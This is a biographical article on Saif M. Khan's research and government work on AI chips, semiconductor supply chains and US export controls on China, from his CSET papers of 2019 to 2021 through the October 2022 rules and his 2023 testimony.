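# Saif M. Khan: career and work on AI chips and export controls

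## Training in physics and law, and the move to chip research

Saif M. Khan is an American technology-policy specialist who works on the chips that run artificial intelligence (AI) and on the rules for selling them abroad. He has been a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a director at the White House National Security Council, a senior advisor to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, a counselor to the Secretary of Commerce and, most recently, a fellow at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. From 2019 he published proposals for export controls, which require a government license before a listed item may go to a given country or user, or for a given use. He aimed to keep China dependent on the United States and its allies for advanced chips. In October 2022, while Khan worked at the White House, the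 US government imposed sweeping controls of this kind. The public evidence only partly shows how much of that policy came from him.

### Physics, then law

Khan has bachelor's and master's degrees in physics from Wayne State University and a law degree from The Ohio State University's Moritz College of Law. He worked as an intellectual property lawyer for about a decade. According to his CSET biography, his employers included the law firm Brinks Gilson & Lione and Hewlett-Packard. At Hewlett-Packard, he supported software businesses with machine learning portfolios, so he had encountered AI as a commercial product before he wrote about the hardware it runs on.

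This account matches two later biographies, IFP's *Saif Khan* and one from ARLIS, a security research laboratory at the University of Maryland where Khan held a visiting professorship. None of the three gives the years of his degrees, the names of the other technology companies he worked for, or his reasons for leaving legal practice for policy research.

They also omit the date he joined CSET. His first listed paper there, *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, is dated December 2019. CSET received its founding grant in January 2019, so Khan most likely arrived during the centre's first year.

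In a 2021 profile by China Tech Threat, a group that presses for tougher controls, Khan said that policymakers need a deep understanding of both export regulations and the technology they cover in order to aim a control at a security goal while "minimizing collateral effects". His own training fits that description fairly well, although his degrees are in physics, not semiconductor engineering, and the legal work in his biographies is in intellectual property, not trade law.

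### CSET and its funder

Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave Georgetown $55 million over five years to start CSET. (The foundation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.) Its programme officer Luke Muehlhauser announced the centre on 28 February 2019 in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. The founding director was Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Matheny said in Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* that the centre chose AI as a first topic because demand for policy analysis on it had "grown much faster than the supply".

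Open Philanthropy explained its reasons for the grant in detail on its page *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. CSET was to study technology in countries of interest to US policymakers and write for those policymakers. It was also to prepare its staff and students "for key roles within the policy community", so the later moves of CSET researchers into government were consistent with a stated aim.

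On the same page, Open Philanthropy said it thought national security officials were often too focused on technological superiority, and that pursuing it single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races with AI more likely. That view is in tension with Khan's first paper, which, as its title shows, is about keeping a technological lead. In an April 2020 podcast, published as a transcript under the title *Global China's Advanced Technology Ambitions* (Brookings Institution, 2020), Khan argued that Chinese reliance on chips from democracies could prevent such arms races. One of his critics' main disagreements with him is over whether withholding chips eases a rivalry or intensifies it.

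During Khan's time at CSET, the center depended almost wholly on Open Philanthropy, which made two more grants in 2021, of $8 million and $38.92 million, bringing its total to about $102 million. The Hewlett Foundation appears later as a second funder. Its *Georgetown University* lists $3 million in March 2022 for CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity.

### From CSET into government, and the criticism

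Several of Khan's colleagues took senior posts in the Biden administration. Matheny joined in March 2021 and, according to The Wire China, held three White House positions at once, including coordinator for technology at the National Security Council. CSET's *Tarun Chhabra* lists Chhabra as a former senior fellow. He served at the Council from 2021 to 2025, where he led the development of US export control policy, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*. He now heads national security policy at the AI company Anthropic. Ben Buchanan, a member of CSET's founding team, became a director for technology and national security at the Council, the same title Khan held. By December 2024, when he spoke at the event recorded in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), Buchanan was the White House special advisor for AI.

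Critics see these careers as evidence that a small circle backed by one donor is taking hold of policy. The writer Jacob Davis made this case about chips in Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), arguing that "longtermists", people who regard the far future as a central moral concern, were key players in the October 2022 controls. Apart from Matheny, he counted Khan and the former Commerce official Kevin Wolf as the most significant advocates of restrictions to emerge from CSET. In Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), he added that the controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET.

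The third and harshest piece, Davis's *DeepSeek vs Deep State* (2025), calls Khan "the leading spokesman for the semiconductor embargo" and blames the embargo's failure on the CSET circle. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that matched American ones on several tests with, by its own account, about a tenth of the compute (the computing power available to train and run AI systems). Davis argues that the controls had pushed Chinese researchers towards more efficient methods. He writes that investors who had bet on ever more compute lost money within days, while the advisers who had made the same bet kept their jobs. Some CSET affiliates replied that DeepSeek had relied on a dwindling stock of American chips, which Davis finds unconvincing. He also quotes Jack Corrigan, a CSET analyst who had warned against relying entirely on compute, so the centre was less united than his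 argument implies.

Davis's evidence is the record of what CSET people published before the controls and which offices they held when the controls came out. It does not show who drafted the rule or whose advice prevailed, and his own wording ("seem", "apparent") is tentative. Readers of a forum for effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that Davis criticises, discussed his 2023 article in a thread called *Linkpost*. One commenter rejected his claims that the controls had devastated supply chains and had failed to hold China back, but agreed that CSET had been a major contributor to the controls. This agreement carries some weight because it came from a forum for the movement Davis criticises, but the commenter gave no evidence for it.

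Other critics focus on funding. In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian warned that Congress might follow advice from groups funded by Open Philanthropy without knowing about the conflicts of interest behind it. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and some researchers believe that the rules these groups favour would protect established AI companies. Tessa Baker of CSET replied that the centre keeps "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. An Open Philanthropy spokesman called the suggestion of a financial motive "misguided". The dispute is mostly about licences for AI developers and the fear of human extinction, and Khan is not its target.

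The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) criticized the hiring route itself. Matheny had brought Buchanan into the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a law that lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the federal government reimbursed the university each month. Senator Ted Cruz had complained in 2024 that people hired this way might shape policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people". Buchanan replied that he had obeyed every legal and ethics rule, had answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The reimbursement weakens the charge in Buchanan's case, since public money covered the salary. The Washington Examiner also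 acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them. Its article does not name Khan, and his biographies do not give the terms on which he entered government, so it is unclear whether he was hired the same way.

### How a chip is made

The dispute over export controls depends on some details of how chips are made. A chip is a small piece of silicon, and advanced chips carry billions of electrical switches called transistors. According to CSET's *AI Chips*, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years from the 1960s until the 2010s by shrinking them. The industry labels each generation, or "node", with a length in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means a more advanced chip.

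Engineers first design the chip, using specialised software to lay out its circuits. A factory, called a fab, then builds the circuits on a disc of silicon, one layer at a time. For each layer, deposition machines add a thin film of material and the fab coats it with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the coating. Etching machines cut the pattern into the film, and process-control machines check the result. After many rounds, other plants test the chips, cut the disc apart and package each chip in a casing that connects it to the rest of a computer. A fab's machines are collectively called semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME).

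Lithography determines how fine a chip's circuits can be, and very few companies can build the machines for it. Khan described the market in 2019. Immersion lithography, which shines deep ultraviolet light through a film of liquid, was used for chips between the 45 nm and 7 nm nodes, and only the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Nikon sold the machines. Chips at 5 nm and below required EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. ASML was the only supplier of EUV machines, which sold for more than $100 million each. American and Japanese companies led in deposition, etching and process control.

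On the Brookings Institution podcast, Khan put the cost of the most advanced chip fab at around $20 billion. He said dozens of companies had once made leading-edge chips, but only three remained: Intel in the United States, Samsung in South Korea and TSMC in Taiwan.

AI chips are processors specialised for AI calculations, such as graphics processing units (GPUs). They do these calculations much faster and with less energy than a general-purpose processor (CPU), but are worse at other tasks. Khan wrote that training a leading system such as Google DeepMind's AlphaZero could cost tens of millions of dollars on AI chips, and orders of magnitude more on older, less specialised chips. Manufacturers typically made the leading AI chips at the 16 nm node or below, so the most advanced lithography became relevant to AI policy.

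### Export controls as they stood in 2019

A US company that wants to ship a controlled item abroad applies for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls. BIS lists controlled items on the Commerce Control List. Much of the list follows the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which some forty countries agree on which sensitive goods to list but make their own licensing decisions. A separate Entity List names foreign companies and organisations that may not receive specified goods without a licence. The rules also cover knowledge, so an engineer who shares controlled technical information with a foreign national inside the United States has made a "deemed export".

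Exporters can still sell a listed item if officials grant them a licence. Official policy ranges from readily approving applications to refusing them by default, which is known as presumptive denial. In 2019 the American and Wassenaar lists already covered lithography equipment for chips at 45 nm and below, but exporters often got their licences, as Khan pointed out in an endnote to his first paper.

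US exports of semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China more than doubled between 2014 and 2019, according to CSET's summary of a later brief by Khan. He attributed the growth especially to a fall in the number of American machines subject to export controls. Some Chinese chip companies also had "validated end-user" status, which let them import controlled technology under a general licence instead of applying each time. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes US semiconductor policy in the decades before October 2022 as primarily market-driven.

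Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, was a major exception. The Trump administration had put it on the Entity List, with a presumption of denial for export licenses. *The Missing Chips* (Bown 2021) describes this as a clumsy attempt to "starve Huawei of inputs, especially semiconductors". The restriction applied to sales from the United States, but American chip companies often have their products made elsewhere.

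Khan reported that SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, had reached the 14 nm node while the world's leading chipmakers were preparing to produce at 5 nm. SMIC had used machines from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. All three countries already had lithography equipment on their control lists, and their companies were still selling to China.

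## Research at CSET, 2019–2021: AI chips and the semiconductor supply chain

Khan's first CSET paper, a December 2019 memo, dealt with the lithography machines that SMIC and other Chinese fabs were buying. He considered what would happen if the United States, the Netherlands and Japan refused nearly all licences for such sales. He estimated that China's own fabs would eventually be limited to the 90 nm node at best, while leading AI chips needed 16 nm or below. He expected China to keep relying on foreign chipmaking machines for at least a decade. He thought China was held back less by a lack of money or blueprints than by a lack of the know-how that engineers acquire only by doing the work.

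Khan listed drawbacks too. Equipment makers would lose revenue, at least in the short run, and might move operations to countries without controls, as had happened with satellites. China might also retaliate.

The case for export controls depended on AI developers being unable to make do with older chips and on China being unable to replace the foreign machines. Khan and several colleagues spent the next year or so studying both questions.

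### Why older chips are a poor substitute

In April 2020 Khan and Alexander Mann published *AI Chips*. Their argument starts from Moore's Law, the doubling of transistor counts every two years. According to CSET's summary, transistors had shrunk to a few atoms across, and each further reduction required more money and talent, so the doublings were taking longer. Chips specialised for one kind of work had struggled to compete while general-purpose chips improved quickly and sold in huge numbers. Specialised chips began to take market share once that improvement slowed and demand for AI grew.

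AI suits specialised chips because it involves vast numbers of identical calculations that do not depend on one another. An AI chip can do many of them at once, while a CPU works through them in sequence. An AI chip can also use less precise numbers, which takes fewer transistors per calculation. Some designs hold an entire AI algorithm on the chip, which speeds up access to memory.

Khan and Mann concluded that running the same AI application on older or general-purpose chips could cost "tens to thousands of times more". They equated a thousandfold gain in efficiency over a CPU with 26 years of ordinary CPU improvement. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, so this implies one doubling every 2.6 years. That is slower than the classic Moore's Law pace of one doubling every two years, which would produce the same gain in about 20 years.

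*Why AI Chips Matter*, a short companion brief from CSET, attributes the advantage to both manufacturing and design. State-of-the-art manufacturing makes a chip at least 10 times more cost-effective than old technology does. Specialised design multiplies that gain by another 10 to 1,000, for a combined factor of 100 to 10,000. Only the manufacturing gain depends on the machines Khan wanted to withhold, so a Chinese company cut off from them could still design a specialised AI chip and have a domestic fab build it with larger transistors.

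### Where China depended on foreign suppliers

The main evidence on China's suppliers came from *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021), which Khan and Mann wrote with the CSET researcher Dahlia Peterson. Using data from 2019, they divided the industry into segments and estimated how much value each one adds. They then assigned market shares by where companies were headquartered. American companies contributed 39% of the total value, companies from Japan, Europe, Taiwan and South Korea together contributed 53%, and Chinese companies 6%.

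China's 6% is a weighted average. Multiplying each segment's weight by China's share of that segment reproduces it:

| Segment | Share of industry value | China's share of segment | Points towards China's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 38.4% | 7% | 2.69 |
| Chip design | 29.8% | 5% | 1.49 |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | 9.6% | 14% | 1.34 |
| Assembly, testing and packaging machines | 2.4% | 9% | 0.22 |
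| Fab machines | 14.9% | 1% | 0.15 |
| Silicon wafers | 2.5% | 4% | 0.10 |
| Licensed design components | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02 |
| Design software | 1.5% | under 1% | under 0.02 |
| Total | 100% | | about 6.0 |

Fabrication, design and packaging account for 5.5 of the 6 percentage points. The remaining rows, which cover the inputs to those activities, make up 22% of the industry's value, and Chinese companies held only about 2% of that 22%. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that counting by headquarters is imperfect because many American companies keep significant operations in China.

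They used "chokepoints" for items that advanced chips required, that only the United States and its allies produced, and that China had little or no ability to make. EUV and immersion lithography machines headed the list, which also included process-control machines, some deposition and etching machines, design software, and photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography. A policy paper from the think tank Defense Priorities lists the study among overviews of the industry.

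### Withholding machines while selling chips

Khan and Carrick Flynn, a CSET colleague, had already proposed a policy based on these dependencies. *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) urged the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to stop licensing exports to China of lithography machines for chips at 45 nm and below. It also recommended that the three countries presumptively deny export licenses for other machines whose supply they dominated, but keep selling China finished chips for peaceful commercial use.

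The two halves of the policy support each other. China could not make advanced chips without the machines, and Chinese buyers would have less reason to order from domestic fabs if they had a steady supply of imports. China's continuing dependence would then let the democracies refuse chips to its military and surveillance agencies.

Khan and Flynn estimated that the controls could cut China's share of world fab capacity from 15.2% to 10.6%, or from 3% to 0.2% when weighted towards advanced production. These figures assume that China would lose all its capacity at 45 nm and below. They do not indicate how soon that would happen, and machines already in China would wear out only gradually.

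By October 2020, when Khan published *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, the US government had already begun to tighten licensing and had imposed stricter rules on Huawei.

Khan set out the full plan in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (January 2021). Its three goals were to slow the building of fabs in China, slow the improvement of Chinese chip design, and control which chips China could obtain. He listed numbered options for each goal.

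| Goal | Option | What governments would control | Countries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Slow fabs | 1A | Lithography machines | Netherlands, Japan; US and Germany for EUV parts |
| | 1B | Other chipmaking machines | US, Japan, others depending on the machine |
| | 1C | Both of these groups | US, Netherlands, Japan, others as needed |
| | 2 | Photoresists, photomasks (the plates that carry the circuit pattern) and mask-making machines | US, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Germany, Sweden |
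| | 3 | Design software that supports Chinese fabs | US |
| 2. Slow design | 4A | Design software for Chinese chip designers | US |
| | 4B | Licensed chip designs | US, UK |
| | 5 | Data on foreign fabs' processes, which Chinese software makers need | US, Taiwan, South Korea |
| 3. Control chips | 6A | Chips leaving advanced fabs | US, Taiwan, South Korea |
| | 6B | Chips made abroad with allied machines or software | US, Japan, optionally Netherlands |
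| | 6C | Chips made abroad from American or British designs | US, UK |
| | 7 | Designs sent to China for manufacture there | Countries whose companies own the designs |
| | 8 | Large purchases of cloud computing | US and other countries with large cloud providers |

Policymakers would start with the first goal. Option 1A is the simplest, because each lithography machine suits particular chip generations, and a fab without the right machine has no use for the other equipment for those generations. If the Dutch refused, the United States and Japan could fall back on 1B, although China was closest to catching up in those machines. Option 1C would also restrict American products, which might persuade the Dutch and Japanese to join, and it would force China to replace everything at once. Option 2 could take effect sooner, since fabs use up photoresists and must keep buying them.

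If the first goal failed or was politically impossible, policymakers would turn to the second. Khan held options 4A and 4B in reserve because they could hurt American software and design companies, and because Chinese users could pirate the software. The third goal would be practical only if one of the first two succeeded and left China dependent on imports, since otherwise China could make the withheld products itself. To pursue the third goal, governments could use options 6A to 6C together with 8, and would add 7 if China had advanced fabs but could not design advanced chips.

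Khan also had to decide how advanced a fab must be before the controls applied to it. His 2020 paper with Flynn had set the cutoff at 45 nm. He now called that the boldest choice and thought 28 nm or 16 nm more sustainable, partly because SMIC already had substantial capacity at 40 nm. With a 45 nm cutoff, the best chips China could still make would cost about 25 times as much to produce and run as 5 nm chips. They would cost 13 times as much with a 28 nm cutoff and 5 times as much with a 16 nm cutoff.

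Those penalties are large but far below 10,000, because Chinese companies would lose access to advanced manufacturing but could still design specialised chips. A government could probably bear a fivefold cost for a military system it badly wanted, but a company competing with foreign rivals on price would find it much harder to do so.

On finished chips, Khan wrote that the allies should "broadly permit chip exports to China for peaceful, commercial uses" but refuse sales to the Chinese state, supercomputing centres, human-rights violators and anyone working with the military. His reason was partly economic. Private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, compared with about $15 billion a year in Chinese state subsidies, and a broad ban could do American chipmakers severe and lasting harm.

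Khan opposed unilateral controls wherever China could buy from someone else. He wanted the chip-producing countries to form a new group because the Wassenaar Arrangement, which included Russia, would be slow to agree. Under option 6B, the United States could act alone by requiring foreign fabs to get an American licence to sell certain chips made with American technology. It had used a version of this rule against Huawei in 2020, and TSMC had complied. Khan wanted to reserve the rule for major security risks because it imposes American law on allies. *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints*, a CSET brief included in Khan's list of publications, warned that even a friendly country like Taiwan might be reluctant to restrict advanced chips.

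Khan proposed a separate scheme for AI chips. Sellers would first report who was buying them, which types and how many. Governments could then restrict buyers who were developing AI for military purposes, or so unsafely that competitors might cut corners to keep up. Cloud companies would check the identity and plans of customers making very large purchases, because customers can rent computing power without importing chips. The exception for civilian buyers would work only if officials could tell who ended up with the chips. Khan relied mainly on the reporting rules for this, and they would also cover transfers within China.

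### What the controls would cost

Khan expected equipment makers to recover from the loss of Chinese customers. He reasoned that world demand for chips does not depend on where fabs are located, so if China built fewer fabs, other countries would build more and buy the same machines.

Khan estimated what the transition would cost equipment companies. Forecasts from late 2020 put equipment spending by fabs in China at $13.2 billion for 2021, 94% of it with American, Japanese and Dutch companies. At a gross margin of 45% (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods), those companies would lose $5.6 billion a year, or $11.2 billion over two years. A cutoff at 28 nm would reduce the two-year loss to $6.3 billion, and one at 16 nm would reduce it to $920 million. Khan proposed that governments give the affected companies research funding equal to their losses. His estimate assumes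 that sales would recover within two years, and the cost would grow with each extra year that they stayed low.

Three months later, the Semiconductor Industry Association submitted *Risks in the Semiconductor Manufacturing and Advanced Packaging Supply Chain* (2021) to the Commerce Department. The trade group, whose members earn 98% of the American industry's revenue, asked the government to "avoid broad unilateral restrictions" and to coordinate export controls with allies. It warned that companies shut out of important markets could lose the scale that pays for their research.

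Khan agreed with the Semiconductor Industry Association about unilateral controls, and he made much the same argument about finished chips. They differed mainly on chipmaking machines, because he thought new customers would replace the Chinese ones. Both wanted public money for new American fabs. The association also estimated that fully self-sufficient supply chains in every region would take at least $1 trillion in extra investment and raise chip prices by 35% to 65%. This estimate is an argument against American self-sufficiency, but it also shows how much China would have to spend to escape the controls.

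Khan expected China to respond in one of several ways. It could restrict raw materials such as rare earths, of which it supplied 80% of American imports between 2015 and 2018. He thought this threat was limited because, after China briefly cut rare-earth exports in 2010, its share of world primary production fell from 97% to 71% by 2018. It could punish foreign companies through its new Unreliable Entities List, or let Chinese firms sue companies that obeyed American rules. Khan judged drastic action unlikely, since it would drive foreign supply chains and expertise out of the country. China could also speed up its own toolmaking through subsidies, recruitment and hacking.

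### China's toolmaking since 2019

Khan studied that last possibility with Will Hunt and Peterson in CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, published in 2021. They thought catching up would be exceptionally difficult but "not impossible", and that imported components, subsidies, copied or stolen designs, experienced engineers, and cooperation with Chinese fabs could help. About 1,100 Chinese nationals worked for toolmakers outside China. Few returned to China, but those who did often took top jobs.

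The fifth item complicates the policy. A new machine needs years of testing in a working fab, and Chinese toolmakers had struggled to find fabs willing to do it while better foreign machines were on sale. Export controls make it harder for them to import components and copy foreign machines, but also give Chinese fabs a strong reason to work with local suppliers.

According to figures CSET published in July 2025, Chinese companies raised their share of the world market for etching and cleaning machines from under 3% to almost 9% between 2019 and 2024, and for deposition machines from 2% to 7%. They gained almost nothing in lithography, where China's main company, SMEE, had 4% of the market for one older type of machine. Market share trails behind technical progress, and these figures leave out machines that companies build for their own use. Still, halfway through the decade that Khan's 2019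 forecast covered, lithography remained the barrier he had described, and China had advanced mostly in the other machines, where he had thought its prospects were best.

Analysts disagree about how much the controls caused the gains. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that broad, unilateral American restrictions "turbocharged" China's effort to stop using American machines. Another CSIS paper, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, points out that the toolmaker AMEC received state investment in 2015, and that its competitor Naura received $1.3 billion in 2021, before the Biden administration's controls. It adds that China progressed most in sectors without controls.

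The dates show that China wanted its own toolmakers regardless of the controls, but Chinese fabs might have bought local machines less readily if foreign ones had stayed available. CSET concluded that the controls had "almost certainly" added to demand for local machines. CNAS (2023) warned that American chokepoints would become vulnerable over time. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* nonetheless finds that the controls have significantly set back China's production of AI chips. Both can be right if China makes fewer advanced chips now but ends up with a stronger equipment industry later.

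### Testimony to the Senate

On 17 March 2021, Khan testified before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. His written statement, *Advancing Effective U.S. Policy for Strategic Competition with China* (2021), covered a wider range of topics than his papers. He told the senators that the American lead in technology might not last. The United States paid for 28% of the world's research and development and China for 26%, but the United States and six allies together paid for more than half. He therefore wanted the United States to work more closely with its allies and make it easier for foreign scientists and engineers to become permanent residents.

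Khan asked Congress to fund new American fabs generously and to tighten multilateral controls on chipmaking machines. He did not ask for a broad ban on selling chips to China. He also called AI systems "fragile and error-prone" and said that using them in critical systems without checking their reliability posed grave risks. He said the United States should work with its allies on AI safety research and testing, and look for ways to cooperate with competitors, "including China", so that countries would not abandon caution to get ahead.

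## Government posts from 2021 to 2025: White House, Congress and Commerce

Khan left CSET for the White House some time after his March 2021 testimony, though his published biographies do not give the date. He became Director for Technology and National Security at the National Security Council, where, according to IFP, he worked on semiconductor, AI and quantum information policy.

While at the Council, Khan was also Visiting Professor of the Practice at ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory. He may have been on loan to the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the law Matheny used to hire Buchanan, but this is a guess based on his holding both posts at once.

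Khan became Senior Advisor to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party no earlier than January 2023, when the House created the committee by 365 votes to 65, as The Wire China reported. By 4 December 2023 he was senior advisor to the Commerce Secretary for critical and emerging technologies, according to an Axios (2023) article that day listing him as a witness for a coming hearing. If he held these jobs one after another, he spent less than eleven months at the committee. The ARLIS biography mentions the Council but not the committee, which suggests that he worked at the Council first and was there in October 2022.

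He later became Counselor at Commerce, and IFP calls him the Secretary's principal advisor and coordinator on AI policy. IFP does not say when he was promoted or when he left. It was publishing his work by October 2025.

### What a Council director decides

The National Security Council is the president's forum for foreign and military policy, and its staff coordinate the departments. Directors, who are mid-level members of that staff, typically write papers, bring together officials from different departments and draft options for their superiors. If the departments disagree, the question goes to a meeting of their deputy heads, then to the cabinet secretaries and the national security adviser, and finally to the president.

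BIS issues the export controls and reviews licence applications with the departments of State, Defense and Energy. Directors do not sign regulations. They can have a lot of influence over which options reach the senior meetings, but little of that work is public.

### The rules of October 2022

National security adviser Jake Sullivan described the change in policy in a speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the rules came out. He said the United States had previously tried to "stay only a couple of generations ahead" in key technologies, but he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, as quoted by JD Supra.

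BIS announced the new controls on 7 October. Sellers needed a licence to send China any chip that could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. CSIS explains that the second condition exempted chips for single machines, such as game consoles, but covered those that developers link together to train large AI models. BIS told sellers to expect a refusal. The licence requirement applied to every buyer in China, including American companies with data centres there.

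CSIS traces this breadth to earlier failures. In 2015 the Obama administration barred Intel from selling its best Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, but the centres kept getting them through shell companies. CSIS infers that the Biden administration had given up trying to separate military buyers from civilian ones.

The controls also covered chips made outside the United States with American technology. Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, said in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022) that a Chinese company, for example, could no longer have TSMC make its most advanced AI chips and ship them back.

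BIS restricted fabs' access to American machines for making processors at roughly 16 nm or below and advanced memory chips. Chinese fabs already working at that level, such as SMIC's 14 nm plant, also lost access to many older American machines. Foreign companies' fabs in China could still get licences case by case. BIS also restricted parts for Chinese toolmakers and barred "US persons" (citizens and green card holders) from supporting advanced Chinese fabs. Ambrose (2022), in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, reported that companies had to suspend some activities in China immediately.

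### How the rules compare with Khan's 2021 brief

| Subject | Khan's brief, January 2021 | Rules of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Restrict machines for advanced fabs, with 28 nm or 16 nm as the more sustainable cutoffs | Refuse American machines to Chinese fabs at about 16 nm and below |
| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | No separate option | Require licences |
| Finished chips | Keep selling for civilian use, but refuse the state, the military and supercomputing centres | Refuse all buyers in China above a performance limit |
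| Chips made abroad with American technology | Control them only for major security risks | Control them from the start |
| American staff | No separate option | Bar them from supporting advanced Chinese fabs |
| Cloud computing | Check customers making very large purchases | No control |
| Allies | Act together wherever China could buy from someone else | Act first and negotiate afterwards |

The machine controls are the closest match. The two plans also share an argument about sequence. Khan had written that withholding chips would be practical only if China could not make its own. CSIS makes the same point about a restriction, made public on 1 September 2022, that stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China. On its own, it would have given Chinese chip designers the customers they lacked, but the October controls on machines and foreign manufacturing made it much harder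 for those designers to get their chips made.

The largest difference is that the 2022 rules entirely removed the exception for civilian buyers of the most powerful AI chips. The rules were still narrower than the broad ban Khan had warned against, since most chips fell below the limit.

The controls differed only modestly from Khan's recommendations on allies. Estevez said that about eleven of the newly controlled types of machine came only from American companies, so China had no other supplier for the time being, which met Khan's condition for acting alone. Khan had also suggested that restricting American products might persuade the Dutch and Japanese to join. Estevez said the allies had asked the United States to show that it had "skin in the game", and he called the controls a "down payment". He conceded that ASML or Tokyo Electron could eventually develop competing machines. CNAS's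 *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) described the decision as a trade-off between acting alone at once and taking longer to get allies to join.

The resemblance does not prove that Khan wrote the controls, since his proposals had been public for almost two years and several other officials knew CSET's work well. The accounts that credit individuals name other people. Ambrose calls Sullivan an architect of the controls, and the Washington Examiner cites a Semafor description of Buchanan as "one of the key architects". When Estevez listed who was negotiating with allies, he mentioned himself, Sullivan, the Commerce Secretary and national security staff, but not Khan. Davis singles Khan out, but only as an advocate of restrictions. Khan probably worked on the policy in some way, since chips were part of his job at the Council, but what he contributed is unknown.

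### The complaint of October 2023 and the update

Companies soon found ways around the 2022 limits. Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips with connections to other chips slow enough to stay below the 600-gigabyte limit. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* adds that Chinese developers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

In September 2023, Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone was found to contain a 7 nm processor from SMIC, which had made it with deep ultraviolet lithography machines, forming each fine pattern from several simpler exposures. The first option Khan set out in 2021 would have withheld such machines from China, but the Dutch did not agree to restrict their most advanced immersion machines until March 2023.

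In a letter to Sullivan on 6 October 2023, two Republican chairmen, Michael McCaul and Mike Gallagher, complained that BIS had failed to update and enforce the 2022 rules (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2023). They accused the bureau of listening to the companies it regulates more than to Congress. They called for tighter rules, a licence requirement for cloud services that gave Chinese companies access to restricted computing power, and support for full financial sanctions against SMIC and Huawei.

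The chairmen's most specific charge was that in August 2023 BIS had taken 27 companies off its list of unverified buyers, after an average of 728 days on it, instead of moving them to the Entity List. BIS had said in 2022 that it could move a foreign company to the Entity List if the company's government blocked an inspection for 60 days. The removals are better evidence of lax enforcement than SMIC's new processor, which depended partly on foreign machines that the 2022 rules did not cover.

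Estevez had answered similar criticism at the CNAS event a year earlier. He said BIS approved about 67% of licence applications for China, not the 95% that critics cited, and that its single export control officer in Beijing could draw on intelligence analysts and allied governments. He also said he could use more resources.

Gallagher chaired the committee that Khan advised in 2023. Nothing connects Khan to the letter, and he may already have left the committee for the Commerce Department, which the letter criticised.

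BIS updated the rules eleven days later, dropping the connection-speed test and bringing the A800 and H800 under control. BIS scores a chip's processing power by multiplying its trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second give a score of 4,800. After the update, a chip scoring as low as 1,600 could be controlled if its performance was high enough for its area. BIS also extended the restrictions to 43 more countries to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips through them. Henshall (2023) reported in *What to Know About U.S. Curbs on AI Chip Exports to China* that the update also tightened limits on chipmaking equipment. Whether Khan worked on the update is undocumented.

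### Testimony for the Commerce Department

Khan testified before the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 13 December 2023, alongside officials from the Energy and Health departments. Six weeks earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI that gave federal agencies more than 100 tasks, according to the committee's *Energy and Commerce Full Committee Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In his written testimony, *Statement of Saif Khan* (2023), Khan described the Commerce Department's share of that work. He spoke for the department, so the statement reflects its policy and not necessarily his own views.

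Khan began with the AI Safety Institute, which the administration had announced that November. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would run it. Its staff would write guidelines for evaluating AI models, provide places to test them, and advise on "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a system fail. Khan said Commerce wanted the institute to remain the government's centre for AI safety research and testing after it completed the order's tasks.

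The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that the Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In January 2026 the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte announced plans to establish it in law. In an August 2026 letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Ro Khanna complained that the administration had removed one director after four days and that the next had resigned within three months.

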